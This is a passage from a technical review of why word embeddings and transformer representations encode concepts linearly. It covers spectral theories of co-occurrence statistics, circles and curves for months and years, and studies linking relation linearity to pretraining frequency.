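where I is the identity matrix, m is the number of contexts per label, and BᵀB counts the attributes that two labels share. The identity matrix comes from the unique identification numbers. With m = 100, a red circle moves with a weight of 201 towards its own label, 100 towards each label that shares its colour or shape, and 0 towards the rest.

This first step reflects meaning but does not reproduce the ideal table exactly. The cosine between the changes to red circles and red squares is 0.43. It is −0.14 for red circles and blue circles, and −0.71 for red circles and blue squares. Colour affects the cosine more than shape does because there are only two colours, so each colour occurs twice as often as each shape. After collapse, all three cosines would be −0.14.

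A further theorem shows that the simple model collapses completely at the end of training if gradient descent reaches the best possible solution. Both theorems hold the label vectors fixed in the collapsed arrangement, but simulations that trained them gave the same two phases. The complete collapse depends on the rescaling to length 1. Without it, the model keeps its semantic structure even at the end of training. Transformers have a similar rescaling after the last layer.

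Collapse was also uneven across layers. In the colour–shape language, earlier and middle layers could still separate contexts by shared attributes when the last layer grouped them mostly by label. In the other two languages, the upper layers often separated contexts both by attribute and by label.

Zhao and colleagues measured collapse in models trained on the same examples up to 10,000 times. A large language model, which trains on most of its text only once, may never leave the early phase, but the experiments did not include training on fresh text. They also used only one kind of context, so they don't show how much the first ten or so tokens of each text, where contexts do repeat, contribute to the structure of the rest.

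## 2025–2026: lines and circles from the co-occurrence spectrum

Whole contexts rarely repeat in a training set, but pairs of neighbouring words do, and word-embedding models learn only from these pairs. After ten years, theory still did not explain which part of the PMI table an embedding with a few hundred dimensions keeps, or why that part contains parallel differences. In 2025, two overlapping groups of researchers took up these questions by working out the eigenvectors of co-occurrence tables. An eigenvector of such a table gives every word a score. Multiplying the table by these scores returns the same scores times a number, the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the table's structure.

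### The table that training fits

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified the training loss and then solved the simpler problem. In skip-gram with negative sampling, a real pair whose vectors have inner product x costs log(1 + exp(−x)), and a fake pair costs log(1 + exp(x)). For small x, these costs are close to log 2 − x/2 + x²/8 and log 2 + x/2 + x²/8. If a pair's real appearances have total weight a and its fake ones total weight b, completing the square gives the pair's total cost as

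(a + b)/8 · (x − T)² + constant, with T = 2(a − b)/(a + b)

With one fake pair for every real one, a is proportional to P(i, j) and b to P(i)P(j), so the target for words i and j is

T(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

This is the gap between the actual and the chance rate of co-occurrence, divided by the average of the two rates.

| How often the pair occurs, compared with chance | T | PMI |
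|---|---|---|
| Never | −2 | −∞ |
| Half as often | −0.67 | −0.69 |
| Equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 40 times as often | 1.90 | 3.69 |

For ordinary pairs, T is nearly the same as PMI, but it always stays between −2 and 2. These limits come from the approximation. The true loss for a real pair keeps falling as x grows, while the approximate loss rises once x passes 2.

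Suppose that a + b is the same for every pair and that each word has a single vector for both centre and context. Training then minimizes the unweighted sum of squared errors between the inner products and T. By a classical theorem, the best fit with K dimensions keeps the K eigenvectors of T with the largest eigenvalues, provided these are positive. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each word's coordinate is its score times √λ. This formula gives the trained vectors directly from the word counts, up to a rotation of the whole space.

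Weighting all pairs equally requires training to reduce the influence of frequent pairs. The original software does something similar by skipping many occurrences of frequent words and flattening the frequencies from which it draws fake neighbours. Finding the best fit for arbitrary weights is NP-hard, so a general formula is unlikely.

The same patterns also determine the course of training. If the vectors start out tiny and random, they align with the leading eigenvectors while still tiny. The strength S of each pattern then follows dS/dt = S(λ − S), which gives S-shaped growth. Zhao and Thrampoulidis had obtained the same growth by assuming that the vectors start out aligned. Karkada and colleagues derive the alignment, though one step of their argument is not yet rigorous. Because the model again learns the strongest patterns first, a large model partway through training has nearly the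 same vectors as a smaller model at the end of training.

To see how much the simplifications matter, they trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The table compares the results by accuracy on the standard analogy test and by agreement with MEN, a set of human ratings of word similarity.

| Vectors | Analogies | MEN |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram with negative sampling | 68.0% | 0.744 |
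| Training with the approximate loss | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Leading eigenvectors of T, no training | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Least-squares fit to PMI, negative entries set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| Least-squares fit to PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The fit to plain PMI does badly because it uses its dimensions to fit pairs that hardly ever occur together, whose PMI is extremely negative. At least on this test, these extreme values seem to be a larger problem than the equal weighting of pairs, which Levy and Goldberg had suspected. The eigenvectors of T also weight all pairs equally, yet they score within two points of skip-gram.

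The trained models also learned similar patterns. In both, the strongest pattern picks out personal names such as "jones" and "scott", the second picks out government, and the third picks out geography, all common topics on Wikipedia. Warfare appears around the eleventh. By the hundredth, the words closest to a pattern have no obvious theme.

None of the three strongest patterns is a concept like tense or gender, so Karkada and colleagues examined the difference vectors from the analogy test, such as "went" minus "going". Each lies mostly along a handful of leading patterns, and for this relation several of those patterns have to do with history or change over time. The researchers then took the roughly 30 difference vectors of a relation and computed the table of their inner products. One eigenvalue of this table was far larger than the others, which followed the distribution expected of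 random vectors. Each difference is thus a shared vector plus something close to noise, which fits the average cosine of 0.51 that Arora and colleagues had measured.

As dimensions are added, the shared vector first grows stronger relative to the noise, then weaker. Relations with a higher peak ratio of shared vector to noise also had higher analogy accuracy. Accuracy doesn't necessarily fall when the noise grows, because extra dimensions also spread the words out. Japan plus Paris minus France may land further from Tokyo than before, but every competing word is also further from that point.

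These are measurements on Wikipedia. They leave open why the leading patterns of a co-occurrence table should combine into parallel differences at all.

### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues proposed a model of text in which the leading patterns must do so. The model represents each word by d binary attributes, such as royal or common and male or female. Here d is the number of attributes, not the number of vector dimensions as before. Each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence ratio P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) by its own factor. If both values of an attribute are equally common, this factor is 1 + s when words i and j have the same value and 1 − s when they differ, where the strength s is between 0 and 1.

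The table of ratios for the whole vocabulary is then the Kronecker product of the d attributes' 2 × 2 tables. The Kronecker product of two tables replaces each entry of the first with a copy of the second multiplied by that entry, and repeating this for each remaining attribute gives the full table. The model has an exact solution because the eigenvectors of a Kronecker product are products of the small tables' eigenvectors.

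Suppose royalty has strength 0.5 and gender has strength 0.2. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ in gender, so their ratio is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and their PMI is log 1.2 ≈ 0.182. The other ratios are 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 for a word with itself, 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 for "king" and "man", and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "king" and "woman".

| PMI | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.588 | 0.182 | −0.511 | −0.916 |
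| queen | 0.182 | 0.588 | −0.916 | −0.511 |
| man | −0.511 | −0.916 | 0.588 | 0.182 |
| woman | −0.916 | −0.511 | 0.182 | 0.588 |

Subtracting the row for "queen" from the row for "king" gives (0.405, −0.405, 0.405, −0.405), up to rounding, and subtracting "woman" from "man" gives the same. The table has three patterns with nonzero eigenvalues. Royalty, which scores the royals +½ and the commoners −½, has the eigenvalue 2.20. Gender has 0.81, and the pattern that gives every word the same score has −0.66. That last pattern can only add the same amount to every vector, so it drops out of all differences. With the other two as coordinates, the words are at

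king (0.74, 0.45), queen (0.74, −0.45), man (−0.74, 0.45), woman (−0.74, −0.45)

The four word vectors form an exact parallelogram, with king minus queen and man minus woman both equal to (0, 0.90). Each attribute has its own coordinate, so a linear probe can read it without error. The parallelogram forms in stages during training. If both patterns start at a strength of 0.0001, royalty reaches half its final strength at t = 4.6 and gender at t = 11.1. In between, "king" and "queen" have almost the same vector.

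The general case works the same way because the logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum. If the two values of an attribute are written as +1 and −1, its contribution to the PMI of two words is a constant plus γ times the product of their values, with γ = ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)]. The PMI table is therefore a constant plus one product term for each of the d attributes, so it has at most d + 1 nonzero eigenvalues. Twenty attributes allow over a million words, but 21 dimensions are enough to reproduce their PMI table exactly. If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, there are extra terms that each depend on only one of the two words, but the limit of d + 1 still holds and the analogies remain exact.

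Swapping "king" for "queen" changes the ratio with any third word only through the gender factor, so the ratio condition holds exactly. Assuming that attributes are independent is in effect assuming the ratio condition, and Korchinski and colleagues do not derive this independence from a more basic assumption. They instead show which patterns such a table contains and in what order. Because attributes differ in strength, the model also produces the uneven spectrum that the random-walk model did not predict.

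### PMI against raw ratios

The model also explains why vectors built from PMI do better on analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios. For the four words, the table of ratios has eigenvalues 4, 2, 0.8 and 0.4, which correspond to the constant, royalty, gender, and the product of royalty and gender. The product groups "king" with "woman" and "queen" with "man". Three-dimensional vectors omit it, so the analogy is exact. Adding the fourth dimension puts king minus queen and man minus woman 71 degrees apart.

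With more attributes, the product of two strong attributes can displace a weaker attribute. If two attributes have strengths 0.9 and 0.8, their product ranks like an attribute of strength 0.72, well ahead of one of strength 0.2. In the PMI table, all such products have an eigenvalue of zero. In the table T, the product pattern for the four words has an eigenvalue of only 0.03, compared with 0.75 for gender, so a model will usually have too few dimensions to include the product.

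Korchinski and colleagues compared raw co-occurrence ratios with their logarithms on the 19,544 questions of the standard analogy test, using Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words. They added 0.01 to every ratio to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The logarithms gave higher accuracy, which levelled off as dimensions increased. In simulations with eight attributes of widely varying strength, the logarithms reached 100 percent accuracy with eight or more dimensions. Raw ratios reached 100 percent only when all attributes had nearly the same strength and the model included complete groups of patterns, such as all single attributes or all products of two attributes.

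### Noise, missing words and deleted pairs

Real co-occurrence counts deviate from any such model. If the deviations are independent noise in each entry of the PMI table and the vocabulary is large, they hardly change the leading eigenvectors, unless two attributes have almost equal eigenvalues and mix. An attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words n, since every word carries information about the attribute, while the largest eigenvalue of pure noise grows only like √n. With 10,000 words, an attribute of strength 0.2 has an eigenvalue of about 2,000. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, five times the attribute's effect on any single entry, has a largest eigenvalue of only about 200.

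Dimensions beyond those that encode the attributes add only noise, and in the simulations they eventually make the analogies fail. This protection has the same weakness as the one Arora and colleagues proposed, because related exceptions such as "bee" and "hive" form a pattern of their own rather than independent noise. In a corpus with enough text about beekeeping, that pattern would remain in the vectors.

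Unlike most of the results of Jiang and colleagues, the model does not require a word for every combination of attributes. Removing a word deletes one row and one column of the PMI table, and the remaining values follow the same formula. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept 15 percent of the 4,096 possible words and added noise. Although more than 97 percent of the table was missing, accuracy was excellent with 12 or more dimensions. They also allow a neutral value for words like "seven" that have no gender. This adds a weak pattern that separates neutral words from the others and leaves the contrast between the two poles almost unchanged.

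In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) concluded that the regularity in how embeddings relate pairs like "king" and "queen" does not come mainly from sentences that mention both words. When they removed the text in which such pairs occur together, analogies still worked.

In the four-word table, deletion sets the two entries of 0.182, for "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman", to zero. The eigenvalue of royalty then falls from 2.20 to 2.01, that of gender rises from 0.81 to 0.99, and the eigenvectors don't change. The product pattern gains an eigenvalue of 0.18, which is smaller than the other two, so a two-dimensional embedding leaves it out and the parallelogram is still exact. In a large vocabulary the effect is even smaller, because each word loses only one entry out of thousands and its gender is still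 evident from how often it occurs near "he", "she", "beard" and other gendered words.

Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on Wikipedia by deleting each relation's word pairs from the PMI table, and accuracy fell very little. This is evidence against the csPMI account of Ethayarajh and colleagues, which relates the distance between "king" and "queen" to how often the two words occur together. Under that account, the words would be infinitely far apart if they never occurred together.

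In the attribute model, each attribute has its own eigenvector when both values of every attribute are equally common and the attributes differ in strength. In Wikipedia, a relation such as tense is spread over several eigenvectors, most of which also encode a topic. Attributes that tend to occur together would produce such mixtures, but the model assumes that attributes are independent. Korchinski and colleagues note that their model also leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes arranged in a hierarchy.

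### Months on a circle

Unlike binary attributes such as royalty, months and years have positions on a scale. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) assume that the co-occurrence ratio of two such words depends only on the distance between their positions, a property they call translation symmetry. For example, "March" should occur near "May" as often, relative to chance, as "September" occurs near "November". Months in Wikipedia follow this rule closely, and their co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance.

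Under this assumption, the eigenvectors are waves. Place the words evenly around a ring, let C(a) be the table's entry for two words at distance a, and give the word at position x the score cos(kx), where k fits a whole number of waves into the ring. When the table acts on these scores, the two words at distance a from x contribute

C(a)·[cos(k(x − a)) + cos(k(x + a))] = 2C(a)·cos(ka)·cos(kx)

This equals the original score at x multiplied by a number that does not depend on x. The same holds for every distance, so the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave with the same wavelength has the same eigenvalue.

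In a small example with the four seasons, the table's entries are 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The eigenvalues are 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 2 for the constant pattern, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for both the cosine and the sine wave, and 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4 for the pattern that alternates in sign. Multiplying each pattern's scores by √λ, where λ is its eigenvalue, gives the vectors.

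| Season | Constant (2) | Cosine (0.8) | Sine (0.8) | Alternating (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Spring | 0.71 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.32 |
| Summer | 0.71 | −0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Autumn | 0.71 | 0 | −0.63 | −0.32 |

In the plane of the cosine and sine columns, the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The last column raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. The word vectors for the twelve months also form a saddle when plotted in three dimensions.

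"One season later" has no single direction in this space. In the plane of the circle, the step from winter to spring is (−0.63, 0.63), and the step from spring to summer is (−0.63, −0.63), at a right angle to it. Adding the first step twice to winter gives (−0.63, 1.26), which is not the position of any season. But the step from autumn to summer equals the step from winter to spring, so "warmer" does have parallel differences in the plane.

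### Years on a curve

Unlike months, years lie on a scale with two ends. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for a C that declines exponentially with distance, C = exp(−|x − y|/σ), with positions x and y between −1 and 1. With the average subtracted, the patterns alternate between sines and shifted cosines. Their frequencies k no longer fit a whole number of waves into the scale. For the sines, k must satisfy tan k = −σk. Each wave's eigenvalue is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²), so slow waves dominate and faster ones contribute progressively less.

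If the scale runs from 1700 to 2020 and σ = 1, co-occurrence declines by a factor of e over 160 years. In the two strongest dimensions, 1700 is at (−0.73, −0.54), 1860 at (0, 0.60) and 2020 at (0.73, −0.54), and the other years lie on an arch through these points. The step from 1700 to 1860 is (0.73, 1.14), and the step from 1860 to 2020 is (0.73, −1.14). The two steps cover the same length of time, but their directions differ by 115 degrees, so linearity in the sense of parallel differences fails.

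A linear probe can still recover the year, because a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line. The first coordinate is a slow sine wave that rises through most of the scale, flattens towards the ends, and turns back slightly after about 1984. A probe that uses only this coordinate has a root-mean-square error of about 20 years. Adding the right multiple of the third coordinate, a faster sine wave, straightens much of the bend and reduces the error to 8.5 years. Adding the fifth coordinate reduces it to 5 years.

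Karkada and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for evenly spaced positions on a ring. With r dimensions, a suitable probe's squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r. For positions on a two-dimensional map, the rate is 1/√r. They tested the prediction on word vectors for the years from 1900 to 2020, fitting probes to 60 randomly chosen years. The error on those years fell with the number of dimensions as predicted. On the other years, the error rose sharply when the probe had about as many dimensions as training years and could fit them exactly. Penalizing large probe weights removed this peak.

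A linear probe can recover the year from a point on such a curve, but steering by adding the difference between two years' vectors can move a point off the curve. For example, adding the step from 1700 to 1860 to the vector for 1860 gives (0.73, 1.74). A probe on the first coordinate would decode this point as 2020, but it is far from the vector for 2020 and from every other year's vector.

The vectors for years in Wikipedia follow the predicted curves, with visible kinks at the two world wars, where the many articles about particular years break the symmetry. Treating phrases like "January 1" as single words gives vectors for 365 calendar dates, and these also match the predicted curves.

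### Months without their neighbours

The circle of months doesn't need the month-to-month entries of the table. The researchers set all of those entries to the chance level, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words and vectors of 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the original values of those entries.

The explanation is the same as for "king" and "queen". Many words are seasonal, with "ski" more common near "December" and "beach" near "August", and each of them carries information about where the months belong. Karkada and colleagues turn this into a model with the time of year as a latent variable t. Every seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is largest at zero and averages zero over the year. If two neighbouring words are independent given t,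 averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)·[1 + G(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where G(Δ) is the average of g(u)·g(u + Δ) over the year. The co-occurrence ratio therefore depends only on the distance between the two peaks, so the model derives the translation symmetry that the earlier argument had to assume. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the months' mutual entries changes only 144 numbers out of 625 million.

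A table of just the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle of months in the right order, even with the month-to-month entries still at the chance level. The circle did not reappear when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

### One table, two shapes

Karkada and colleagues combined the two theories in a single model. They gave each word a time of year and a list of binary attributes, which affect co-occurrence independently. The PMI table is then the sum of a seasonal part and an attribute part, and each of its eigenvectors with a nonzero eigenvalue is a seasonal wave, a single attribute or the constant. The gender differences are still parallel and the months still form a circle, in perpendicular subspaces of the same embedding space.

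A binary attribute is the smallest case of the same mathematics. A ring with two positions has only one wave besides the constant, equal to +1 at one position and −1 at the other, so the attribute takes up one dimension and becomes a direction. With three or more positions, the longest wave has both a cosine and a sine form, and these two dimensions arrange the words in a circle. Whether a concept becomes a line or a curve therefore depends on how many values it has and how co-occurrence declines from one value to the next.

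Language models also contain such curves. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) and *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) reported circles for concepts such as days of the week, months and hues. These circles are counterexamples to the claim that every concept is a single direction. If the spectral account is right, the process that produces directions for gender and number also produces these circles, since the same co-occurrence statistics predict both.

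Karkada and colleagues compared their theory with Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They gave it prompts such as "In the year 1776" and took the residual-stream vector at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years an open curve, much like the predictions and the word vectors. Gemma splits years into digits and so gives 1735 and 1835 similar vectors. This adds stripes to the table of similarities between years, which the theory does not predict. "May" is out of place among the word vectors because it is also a verb, but in Gemma a prompt that makes the meaning clear gradually moves it onto the circle. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main patterns varied slowly across the map, as predicted. The comparison for Gemma leaves out its strongest pattern, which mostly marked states with two-token names such as New York.

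These comparisons are mainly visual. The theory predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well but usually gets their absolute size wrong, partly because the simpler derivation assumes a table with no negative eigenvalues, while about half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative. A circle with the months in the right order is also a fairly weak test of the theory, since any vectors whose inner products depend only on the distance between months, and decline with it, will form one. The match with Gemma is therefore consistent with an origin in word-pair counts, but it does not rule out that a transformer arrives at the same similarities in another way.

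## 2024–2026: whether linearity in transformers follows the data

The spectral theory matched Gemma's representations of months and years, which are common in any large corpus. Comparing common concepts with rare ones is a harder test, because several of the theories predict a difference between the two.

In the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues, an attribute's eigenvalue grows with the number of words it applies to. For example, an attribute that applies to all 10,000 words in a vocabulary and has an eigenvalue of 2,000 stands out from noise of 200. If it applied to only 300 of those words and the rest were neutral, its eigenvalue would fall to 60 and it would be lost in the noise. Concepts with large eigenvalues should also appear earlier in training. *How Cross-Entropy Learns Data Modes* derives a similar order for a two-layer linear network with cross-entropy loss, in which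 patterns emerge one after another.

The gradient-descent account also predicts that difference vectors will be less parallel for rare words. The vectors become parallel only once their shared part has outgrown their random starting values, and rare words get fewer updates. The log-odds theorem of Jiang and colleagues does not predict this, because it requires equal ratios, which rare words can have as easily as common ones.

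### A linear map from subject to answer

The main test of these predictions uses facts, such as which instrument a musician plays, and a measure of linearity from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the residual-stream vector at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the last layer's vector at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute o from s in a complicated, non-linear way. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a single linear map could replace that computation for all musicians:

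o ≈ βWs + b

W is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that shows how each coordinate of o responds to a small change in each coordinate of s. Both W and b are averages over eight examples of the relation. The factor β is needed because the averaged map understates how much the answer depends on the subject. Suppose b gives "piano" a 3-point lead over "trumpet" for every musician, and Ws gives "trumpet" a 2-point lead over "piano" for Miles Davis. "Piano" scores one point higher overall when β = 1, but "trumpet" scores one point higher when β = 2.

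Apart from the final rescaling, the map gives an answer token y the score g(y)·(βWs + b), which is linear in s for any fixed y. The map therefore amounts to a set of linear probes, one for each possible answer, with weights computed from the model's derivatives instead of learned from labelled examples.

Hernandez and colleagues scored the map in two ways. Faithfulness measures linear readability as the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same first token. Causality measures steerability. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they took o′, the output vector the model computes for the guitarist Cat Stevens. They then used the map in reverse to find the change in s that should turn o into o′, and added that change to s. The edit succeeded if the model then predicted "guitar".

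Neither score requires parallel differences. If W were the identity matrix, the map would only add a fixed vector, as in word-vector analogies. Hernandez and colleagues tried such a fixed shift, and it matched the model much less often than the full map did. The map also worked poorly when they applied it to the subject's initial word vector, so the early layers must add something that makes the answer linearly readable, which a theory of stored word vectors does not cover.

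Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using only facts that the model knew. For 48 percent of the relations, the linear map recovered the answer for a majority of subjects. The clearest failure was the relation between a company and its CEO. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried agreed with it more than 6 percent of the time. Linear methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, and the researchers suggested that these may have too many possible answers for a linear code at a single layer.

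### Counting facts in the training text

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) proposed in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that frequency in the pretraining data explains which relations are linear. Lee and colleagues list this paper as the only empirical analysis of when the linear representation hypothesis holds. Merullo, Smith and colleagues studied GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a family of open models with public training data. They took 25 factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues and dropped one, which matched landmarks to continents, because 74 percent of its answers were Antarctica.

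To measure frequency, they counted how often a subject and its answer, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred in the same training sequence. For OLMo, they reconstructed the training batches and searched about 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 names, which gave exact counts at each of eight checkpoints. For GPT-J, they had to count the documents that contained both names instead. The two methods agreed closely on OLMo's data. They preferred causality to faithfulness as the measure of linearity because a model early in training often predicts the same token for every subject, which makes faithfulness misleadingly high.

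Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average co-occurrence count of a relation's pairs, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the answers. Average causality exceeded 90 percent once a relation's pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Some relations became linear below these thresholds. The higher threshold for the small OLMo is consistent with the idea that smaller models keep fewer patterns, but three models are too few to establish it.

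The checkpoints help separate the effects of frequency and training time. If a relation's pairs average 50,000 co-occurrences over all 2 trillion tokens, spread evenly, they average about 1,000 by the first checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens. Relations this frequent were very likely to be linear by then. If linearity depended only on training time, frequent and rare relations would have become linear at the same time.

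Frequency is harder to separate from knowledge, because a model can't map companies to CEOs it has never learned, and it learns facts better when they occur more often. In the final 7-billion-parameter OLMo, causality and accuracy differed by only 11 percentage points on average. Two of the 24 relations had accuracy far above causality, and both were rare. For stars and their constellations, the model answered 84 percent of questions correctly, but causality was only 44 percent. Those pairs had co-occurred about 21 times on average. The two exceptions suggest that frequency affects linearity beyond its effect on knowledge, though two relations are weak evidence.

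Merullo and colleagues also trained a statistical model to estimate how often names occurred in the training data from the linearity scores and the language model's confidence in its answers. When they fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, it estimated an answer's frequency to within a factor of ten in 65 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent without the linearity scores and 31 percent for always guessing the average. It did less well at estimating how often a subject and answer occurred together. When they fitted it on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, it scored 68 percent, compared with 67 percent for guessing the average. That guess is hard to beat because pair counts cluster around their average, but the result still fits poorly with the idea that pair counts drive linearity.

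The spectral theory gives another reason for caution, since it implies that pair counts should hardly matter. Word analogies survive the deletion of the pairs' own co-occurrences because other words carry the same information. Facts are different from gender here, because text about Apple reveals its CEO only if some of it connects the two. A model may therefore need a pair to co-occur to learn a fact, but those co-occurrences may not be what makes the fact's representation linear.

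### Answer sets and salience

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link between linearity and frequency in OLMo 3, a later model with 7 billion parameters. Across 28 relations, faithfulness, its measure of linearity, correlated somewhat more strongly with the frequency of the answers (rank correlation 0.57) than with pair co-occurrence (0.46), and only weakly with the frequency of the subjects (0.14). These figures don't directly contradict the earlier 0.82, because the paper measured faithfulness instead of causality and counted whole documents.

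A measure that does not use the relation had an even higher correlation, 0.74. Rohweder and colleagues computed an averaged Jacobian for the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for", applied it to the subject's vector, and checked how highly the result ranked the model's answer to the actual question. The answer is salient if, for example, the vector for France already gives "Paris" a high rank before the prompt mentions capitals. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

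They interpret this as evidence that linearity depends mostly on which objects are already salient in the subject's representation. This is compatible with an effect of frequency, since "Paris" may be salient for France because texts about France often mention it. The correlations alone cannot show whether salience matters apart from the training data.

The number of possible answers matters as well. The table shows some of the relations in OLMo 3.

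| Relation | Subjects per distinct answer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete and sport | 63.6 | 95% |
| Country and capital | 1.0 | 88% |
| Landmark and country | 9.2 | 80% |
| Company and headquarters | 4.1 | 54% |
| Star and constellation | 11.7 | 47% |
| Country and currency | 1.3 | 40% |
| Person and father | 1.0 | 7% |
| Company and CEO | 1.0 | 5% |

Relations with many subjects per answer tended to be more linear than expected from their salience. The map can score well on them because they have only a handful of possible answers. Company–CEO, which has a different answer for nearly every company, is almost as non-linear in OLMo 3 as it was in GPT-J. But each country also has its own capital, and the map recovers most capitals, though that score is based on fewer than ten test countries. Countries are few and famous, while the dataset has hundreds of companies. Frequency, fame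 and the size of the answer set vary together across these relations, so a correlation over two dozen of them cannot separate their effects.

Scoring only the first token also distorts the results. For "Which university did this person attend?", the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so the map could match it without identifying a university. For two relations about presidents and years, the first token was a bare space, and measured faithfulness was 100 percent. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, it fell to 74 and 79 percent. Without the correction to these two relations, their main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

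### Commonness times usefulness

Linearity may also depend on more than frequency. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations*, listed for ICML 2026, analyses a model that must compress its information into a low-dimensional vector before predicting the next token. Under simplifying assumptions, including a fixed set of interactions that the model can represent, the cross-entropy loss favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. When the directions are perpendicular, this preference depends on the product of frequency and usefulness.

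For example, a concept that is present in half of all contexts and improves prediction by 0.1 on some scale would have the same priority as one that is present in a tenth of contexts and improves it by 0.5. A common concept that does not help prediction would have no priority. The eigenvalues in the attribute model contain a similar product, the number of words a concept applies to times its effect on each pair. A count of how often "France" and "Paris" co-occur measures only how common the concept is.

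When directions overlap, the theory identifies a subspace of whitened coordinates rather than ranking individual named concepts, as it otherwise does. This subspace does not depend on the choice of basis. The paper's abstract reports that the predicted directions were the most linearly readable in synthetic data, in transformers trained for the purpose and in pretrained language models. Steering along these directions was also the most effective and had the fewest side effects, but this result covers only the controlled settings, not the pretrained models.

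### What becomes linear early in pretraining

Models should learn patterns that many words share before they learn individual facts. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou, 2025) tracked the input and output vectors of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, during training. It correlated the similarities between word vectors with the words' similarities in meaning, grammar or frequency. The correlations with meaning and grammar rose quickly to high values. Vectors of frequent words and of function words such as "the" and "of" settled first. Those of rarer words kept a trace of their random starting values, as the gradient-descent account predicts for words that receive few updates.

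*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) dated the change more precisely for the unembeddings of Pythia models. The vectors reorganized most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. The researchers trained linear probes for 35 broad word categories from WordNet, such as nouns for animals. In the 160-million-parameter model, median accuracy on unseen words rose from 50 percent (chance) to 87 percent by the end of training. All 35 categories had become readable by step 1,000. Word frequency, word length and similar properties could not account for this accuracy, and it fell only to 84 percent when the researchers kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" together in either the training or the test set.

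If the co-occurrence thresholds are right, facts should take much longer to become linear. A relation whose pairs co-occur 5,000 times over OLMo's whole training would reach 1,000 co-occurrences only after a fifth of training. This agrees with the predicted order, in which patterns that involve thousands of words come before facts about single names. The comparison is loose, however, because readable categories in the unembeddings and a linear map between layers are different kinds of linearity, and the evidence comes from different models.

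The timing also depends on the learning rate, not only on the text. He et al. trained models with 31 million parameters on the same text in the same order, from the same starting weights, and varied only the learning rate of the unembeddings. They used a sparse dictionary to break the unembeddings into component directions and recorded when each was strongest. Raising the learning rate from a quarter of normal to four times normal moved the median peak from step 128 to step 32. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. An early peak is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a pattern is strong in the data.

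Measurements that rely on the model's output can also make a concept seem to become linear later than it does. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". By training step 512, a linear probe could read whether the subject was singular or plural from the last-layer vectors of Pythia 6.9B with almost no errors, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The concept was linearly readable before the unembeddings could use it. Causality has the same weakness, since an edit counts only if it changes the model's answer, but the earliest OLMo checkpoint that Merullo and colleagues tested comes 2 percent of the way through training, when the lag is probably small.

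### Changing the corpus

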